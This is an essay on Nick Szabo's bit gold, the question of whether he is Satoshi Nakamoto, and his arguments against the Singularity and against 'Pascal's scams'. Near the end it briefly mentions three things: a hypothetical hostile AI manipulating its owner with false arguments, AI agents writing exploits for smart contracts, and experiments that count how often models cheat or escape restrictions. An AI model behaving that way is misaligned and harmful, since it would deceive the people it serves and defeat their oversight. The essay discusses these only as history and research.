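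In the comments on that 2011 post, Szabo suggested another way to count votes, by the value of the coins each participant owned, so that an attacker would need most of the money. He soon found a weakness in this idea too. An attacker who already had a majority might alter the record to shrink opponents' holdings, which would also reduce their votes.

### Why it took ten years

Szabo wrote the post in reply to *Bitcoin Is Worse Is Better*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2011). Gwern argued that Bitcoin contained no major cryptographic breakthrough and that its parts had been available for at least eight years. In Gwern's view, programmers had overlooked the combination because it was ugly. Bitcoin wastes computing power, and its security depends on honest users having more of that power than attackers.

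Szabo answered the next day that this was hindsight. Few people had read about bit gold, and nearly everyone who heard the idea disliked it. Many libertarians believed that money had to begin as a useful commodity. Szabo thought they had mistaken the economist Carl Menger's account of one way money could arise for the only way. People who favored gold saw no need for an imitation, since companies already offered online payments backed by metal in vaults. By Szabo's account, only he, Dai and Hal Finney pursued such ideas seriously before Nakamoto, and only Finney and Nakamoto built anything. Finney's system, reusable proofs of work, ran on a tamper-resistant card whose software users could verify remotely, though they still had to trust the card's manufacturer.

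Gwern accepted that beliefs about money probably mattered but dismissed the technical changes as "minor details". The use of proof of work to choose who extends the record seems more than a minor detail. Without it, an open version of bit gold would have been vulnerable to anyone willing to run enough fake servers. Gwern's argument about obscurity is stronger, since all such proposals were obscure, including Bitcoin at first.

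### Is Szabo Satoshi Nakamoto?

Nakamoto stopped communicating in 2011 without revealing a real name. Szabo is an obvious candidate because his design for bit gold came so close to Bitcoin. According to the encyclopedia entry *Nick Szabo*, he wrote a comment on his blog in 2008, before Bitcoin's release, about creating a live version of bit gold and asked for help with the programming. In 2013 a blogger called Skye Grey compared writing styles and linked Szabo to Nakamoto's white paper describing Bitcoin. The financial writer Dominic Frisby gathered more circumstantial evidence but admitted he had no proof. Popper wrote in the *New York Times* in 2015 that the most convincing evidence pointed to Szabo.

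The white paper cites b-money but not bit gold, which some readers find suspicious, but Nakamoto may simply not have known bit gold well. In *Wei Dai/Satoshi Nakamoto 2009 Bitcoin emails*, Nakamoto asks Dai how to cite b-money, and Dai is the one who brings up Szabo, although the emails could have been a performance. Nakamoto named both proposals in a 2010 forum post. The altered date on Szabo's blog post proves little either way, because the post's web address still showed the original month.

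Szabo has repeatedly denied being Nakamoto, telling Frisby in 2014, "I'm afraid you got it wrong". He has never hidden the connection between the two designs. Blockworks (2025) reports that in January 2011 he called Bitcoin "an implementation of the bit gold idea". In a May 2011 post, he treated Nakamoto as another person, possibly Finney or Dai. None of this rules him out, since the real Nakamoto would have reason to say the same things.

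The case for Szabo looks weaker beside the cases for other people. A consultancy found Finney's writing the closest match to Nakamoto's it had seen up to then, but the journalist who commissioned the comparison believed Finney's denial after meeting him and examining his emails with Nakamoto. In a 2026 investigation, John Carreyrou of the *New York Times* pointed to Adam Back, relying on Back's invention of hashcash, similarities in writing style, and a drop in Back's mailing-list activity while Nakamoto was active. Back denied being Nakamoto several times and attributed the evidence to coincidence.

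The same newspaper has published cases for two different men, and comparisons of writing style have pointed to three. The candidates read the same mailing lists and wrote about the same problems, so some resemblance is unsurprising. Szabo remains a plausible candidate, but the evidence doesn't establish that he is Nakamoto. Nakamoto could settle the question by signing a message with the private key to some of the earliest bitcoins, but no candidate has publicly done so.

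## The case against the Singularity and against Pascal's scams

Szabo set out his case against the Singularity in a blog post of that name in January 2011. Several of his friends had joined the movement, and he usually let his disagreements with them pass. He told a reader that he had "a bee in my bonnet" this time because some of them kept filling conversations with bad analogies and vague hypotheticals. He preferred to study things that had actually happened, such as law, history and working technology, which he thought also gave him a better idea of what might happen next.

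Szabo also had technical reasons. He had worked extensively with evolutionary algorithms, which generate many candidate solutions, keep the best ones and vary them. He had also written an essay on algorithmic information theory, which measures a thing's complexity by the length of the shortest program that can produce it. He drew on both subjects in the comments under the post, where much of the argument takes place. Gwern and other readers argued with him there.

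### Growth and its limits

Szabo accepted the Singularity movement's premise that computers can help make themselves smarter. He called the idea "by no means off the wall", since computers had helped to design their successors ever since the first compilers and circuit-design software. He thought growth might look exponential or even faster for a time, and the whole economy might speed up, but he expected every such curve to flatten into an S-curve as it approached physical limits.

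Szabo derives the ultimate limit on computing power from the speed of light. Computing power depends on how many particles a civilization can reach, and the volume it can reach grows at most with the cube of time, or eightfold between the 1,000th and the 2,000th year of expansion. A quantity that doubled every two years would grow by a factor of 2^500 over the same period, so the doubling has to stop.

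Gwern replied that the limit is so high that it might as well be infinite. The physicist Seth Lloyd had calculated that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. If a one-kilogram computer of 2011 performed 10^11, its speed could double more than 130 times before reaching that limit, which would take over 250 years at one doubling every two years.

Szabo answered that practical limits come much earlier. Processor speeds had already stopped doubling, and transport, which improved dramatically in the 19th century and most of the 20th, had barely improved since the 1970s. Tim May, who had worked at Intel, added that a leading chip factory cost under $20 million around 1970 and more than $5 billion by 2011, and that chipmakers have to sell enough chips to pay for the next factory. These arguments are better than the cube law, but they don't show how capable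 machines will be when progress levels off, which could be far above human ability.

Szabo also objected to the word "Singularity". If it means a point beyond which nobody can predict, he wrote, then the stock market is a singularity every day. Gwern thought this missed the difference in scale, because climate forecasters argue about a few degrees, whereas nobody could say whether a world with superhuman machines would still contain people. Another reader pointed out that machines able to do an average person's computer work would transform the economy, whatever people called it.

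### Specialized programs against general ones

Szabo's main argument is economic. Modern economies are productive because people divide the work and specialize, and he expected machines to specialize too. Machines had taken over human mental work a piece at a time, first arithmetic, then logic, accounting and typesetting. Around 1900, doing sums in one's head was a main sign of intelligence, and now hardly anyone notices that machines do nearly all of them. Each of these operations had its own period of explosive growth, but intelligence in general did not. Szabo argued that even if somebody built a general intelligence, specialized machines would easily beat it in the market.

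Szabo expected specialized software eventually to do almost all intellectual work, leaving people to entertain and comfort one another, for example in sports and nail salons. People could live on income from shares in the companies that owned the machines. Horses had no such protection when engines replaced them, because they owned nothing. One reader observed that some believers in the Singularity expected a similar future. Szabo differed mainly in expecting it to arrive gradually, one program at a time, with people still in control.

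He supported the economic argument with one from computer science, using AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal general learning agent. AIXI predicts using every computer program that could have produced its observations so far. It gives a program of *k* bits the weight 2^−*k*, so a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about a millionth. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward across all the weighted programs. No computer can run AIXI exactly, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which will ever finish.

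Hutter also described a version with limits on time and program length. There are 2^*k* strings of *k* bits to try, which is about a million for 20 bits and about 10^30 for 100 bits. Szabo noted that even cracking public-key encryption takes less than exponential time, and that most practical algorithms are far faster than that. An algorithm that needs *k*^2 steps would take 10,000 steps for *k* = 100. A specialized program is faster because it starts with some information about its environment, which lets it skip most of the search.

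Gwern questioned what the exponent measures, arguing that it depends on the shortest description of the environment, which might be quite short and doesn't grow as the agent sees more. AIXI would also specialize itself, because each observation rules out some of the programs. A third commenter objected that AIXI assumes unlimited computing power, and that any version a real machine could run would need shortcuts, which usually work better the more specialized they are. That supports Szabo's preference for specialization, but it also weakens his use of AIXI. The computation needed to search every program is a poor guide to how much a general learner needs if it takes shortcuts and accepts good-enough answers.

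Gwern's best reply was that humans are "absurdly inefficient general purpose intelligences", yet they run the economy by using specialized tools they barely understand. A general machine could do the same, and it would only have to earn more than it cost. Szabo answered that humans are collections of special-purpose learning techniques, some inherited and others picked up from parents, school and work. Goldfeder (2026) defends a similar premise, arguing that people seem general only because they can't see their own blind spots. But if people get by without true generality, a machine could replace them without it too.

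The dispute continued in 2012 on LessWrong, a discussion site founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, in the thread *[LINK] Nick Szabo*. A commenter argued that a general AI could always choose or invent a specialized algorithm. Szabo, writing as nickLW, replied that choosing algorithms is itself a specialty, and that markets would select among the programs that do the choosing. A harder question to answer was why evolution produced humans if specialists always win. The commenter's explanation was that specialized methods are efficient but hard to invent, so a general learner is useful where no specialized method exists yet. Szabo never addressed this directly. He did say that he was "far more confident" in his own view than in the opposing one, but that this was nowhere near high confidence.

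General models now do a good deal of specialist work. RealClearBooks' *A Conflict of AI Visions* (2026) describes how updates to Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, persuaded some technology commentators in late 2025 that general AI had arrived. They reasoned that it could in principle do almost any work people do on a computer.

Szabo predicted in 2012 that when a general AI came, it would be "extremely inferior to then-existing algorithms for any particular task". That prediction has failed, because general models are now among the best tools available for programming.

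### What machines can learn

Szabo's experience with evolutionary algorithms led him to another limit. Such a program needs a fitness function, a calculation that scores each candidate. To evolve an electronic circuit, for instance, the program:

1. generates a set of random circuits;
2. simulates each one and scores how well it performs;
3. keeps the best, changes or combines them, and repeats from step 2.

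If the simulation is wrong, the program will produce circuits that work only in the simulation. Computers simulate circuits and simple mechanics well but most of the world badly, so Szabo expected machine learning to advance quickly in fields that can be simulated well and slowly in others. By his count, the computer scientist John Koza had found about twenty useful inventions in twenty years of using these methods, largely in electronics. Szabo also saw no way for the method to improve itself without limit. A computer would have to run each new version of the learning program to score it, so simulating the program would save no time.

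Szabo thought that feeding computers written knowledge would not help much, because almost all of it, including Wikipedia, was "nearly meaningless" to them. Language models have since proved him wrong about this. They learn largely from text written by people, without a simulation of the things it describes, and can use what they learn to answer questions and write software. The other half of his argument, about trial and error, has held up better. Training by trial and error still works best where a computer can check the result, for example by running a program's tests or verifying a mathematical proof.

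Szabo was equally doubtful about copying a human brain into a computer. Engineers build machines in layers so that other engineers can understand them, but the brain evolved without any need to be understandable, so a copy might have to reproduce an enormous amount of detail. A reader suggested starting with a fruit fly, which has about 100,000 neurons, and working up to larger animals. Another commenter, on LessWrong, noted that an AI could borrow the brain's general structure without copying any one person's memories. The difficulty of copying a brain is no obstacle to AI built by other means.

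One of the last commenters on the 2011 post asked whether the advances of Google's DeepMind had changed Szabo's mind, but the thread contains no reply. His 2012 LessWrong comments appear to be his latest substantial public statement on AI, so his opinion of current models is unknown.

### Security as the real problem

Szabo's optimism about human control explicitly assumed that people would keep control of their machines. Owners already lose control of computers to malicious software, which he regarded as the real danger. He called general AI and its "goals" hopelessly vague subjects and argued that the useful questions were all about computer security. He wrote that if one-way functions exist, no computer can crack symmetric-key encryption based on them, in which the same secret key locks and unlocks a message. This would hold regardless of the attacker's intelligence or goals.

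Dai (2012), in *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?*, replied that he had once agreed with Szabo and had written an open-source cryptography library partly to help protect people against future superhuman machines. He had since changed his mind for two reasons. One was that defenders were losing in every field of security except cryptography. Szabo had linked to a 2004 report on virus-safe computing for Windows XP, but eight years later malware was still getting past the newest operating systems. Even programs written for security, such as OpenSSL, had contained serious flaws.

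Dai's other reason was that security can't be defined without reference to goals. Suppose a hostile AI can't break into a person's house or bank account but uses a brilliant, false argument to persuade the owner to serve its aims. The owner has formally kept all of his property, so we can explain what went wrong only by referring to what he wanted before the conversation. The same problem arises if the AI subverts the owner's robot. Dai concluded that fully solving security would be much the same as solving "Friendliness", the problem of giving an AI goals that are good for people.

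In a short reply, Szabo moderated his claim, now ranking security as one of the two most important subjects. The other was law, which he valued as knowledge tested over centuries. He also suggested studying postconditions, statements of what must be true after a program has run, as a precise substitute for goals. Other programs could then ignore the output of any program that violated its postconditions. This would work for a sorting program, whose output is either in order or not. It is much harder to write a postcondition for "gave honest advice", the kind of case Dai had raised.

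Szabo's claim about encryption also depends on his condition that one-way functions exist. Cryptographers usually trust a function because long efforts to reverse it have failed, but a more capable attacker might succeed.

The code around the encryption is easier to attack. In a 2025 project, researchers tested AI agents on 405 smart contracts that attackers had exploited since 2020, and the agents wrote working attacks on many of them. As with The DAO, an attacker could take the money without breaking any cryptography.

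### Pascal's scams

In a comment on the 2011 post, a reader called Zach K argued that people should worry about a hostile AI even if they thought it very unlikely, because it could be so terrible. Szabo compared this to the wager of the 17th-century philosopher Blaise Pascal, who argued that a chance of infinite reward in heaven makes belief in God a good bet. In July 2012 Szabo expanded his answer into a post called "Pascal's scams". A Pascal's scam is a belief that demands effort because of a huge but very improbable outcome, good or bad.

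Szabo attacks reasoning that multiplies the size of an outcome by its probability. For a stake of $1 billion, a 1% chance is worth $10 million, a 0.001% chance is worth $10,000, and a chance of one-millionth of 1% is worth $10. He argues that when evidence is poor, someone who guesses 1% could almost as easily have guessed either of the other figures, so a result that looks exact could be wrong by a factor of a million. Readers on LessWrong also questioned whether anyone values the billionth dollar as much as the first, and Szabo agreed that he should have mentioned this.

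He lists three problems with such beliefs:

1. Nobody can tell a very improbable outcome from an extremely improbable one, because a little new evidence could change the estimate enormously.
2. The consequences are as uncertain as the probability, so efforts to prevent a disaster may do nothing or even bring it closer.
3. Believers usually can't propose a practical experiment or observation that would reduce the uncertainty.

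Szabo's explanation of the first problem, which *Probability* (2013) quotes at length, contains a slip. He writes that new evidence is as likely to raise the probability by some factor as to lower it by the same factor. Suppose the estimate is 1 in 1,000 and the factor is ten. The new estimate would then be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000 with equal chance, which averages about 1 in 200. Anyone who expected this should already believe the probability is about 1 in 200. For 1 in 1,000 to be a consistent estimate, the fall must be ten times as likely as the rise. Szabo adds that human imagination and bias do make a fall more likely, and his argument needs that addition because uncertainty alone is no reason to treat a risk as smaller.

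Low probability alone doesn't make something a Pascal's scam either. A LessWrong commenter brought up asteroids large enough to cause mass extinction, which hit the Earth about once in 100 million years. A search costing roughly $100 million had located over 90% of them. Szabo approved of this spending because astronomers can calculate the odds from orbits, engineers can simulate and test ways to deflect an asteroid, and more observation improves the estimate. Lewis (2022), in *Most\*, small probabilities aren't pascalian*, similarly argues that people sensibly act on chances of around one in a million in aviation safety, voting and asteroid defense. Szabo could accept most such cases, since they usually have good data.

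The main objection in the LessWrong thread was that Szabo had misdescribed his opponents. The Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research group, had explicitly rejected appeals to tiny probabilities and argued that the danger from AI was quite probable. If so, the argument in "Pascal's scams" applies to Zach K but not to the institute. One commenter partly defended Szabo, arguing that a listener who finds the institute's case weak is still weighing a small chance of an enormous loss. A donor would also have to believe that the institute could reduce the risk.

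The same exchange recurred in July 2025, after the user walterbell shared the old post on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. In the comments, collected as *Pascal's Scams* (2025), one person accused people who warn of AI catastrophe of using Pascal's reasoning on half the world. Another replied that anyone who put the chance at only 1% would hardly count as someone who warns of catastrophe. A third described the opposite mistake, made by people who drive without a seat belt because each trip will probably be fine.

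Szabo's third problem has become less serious since 2012, when there was no general AI to experiment on. Researchers can now give real models opportunities to cheat or escape restrictions and count how often the models do so. These experiments provide the kind of observations he asked for, though they don't yield a probability of catastrophe.
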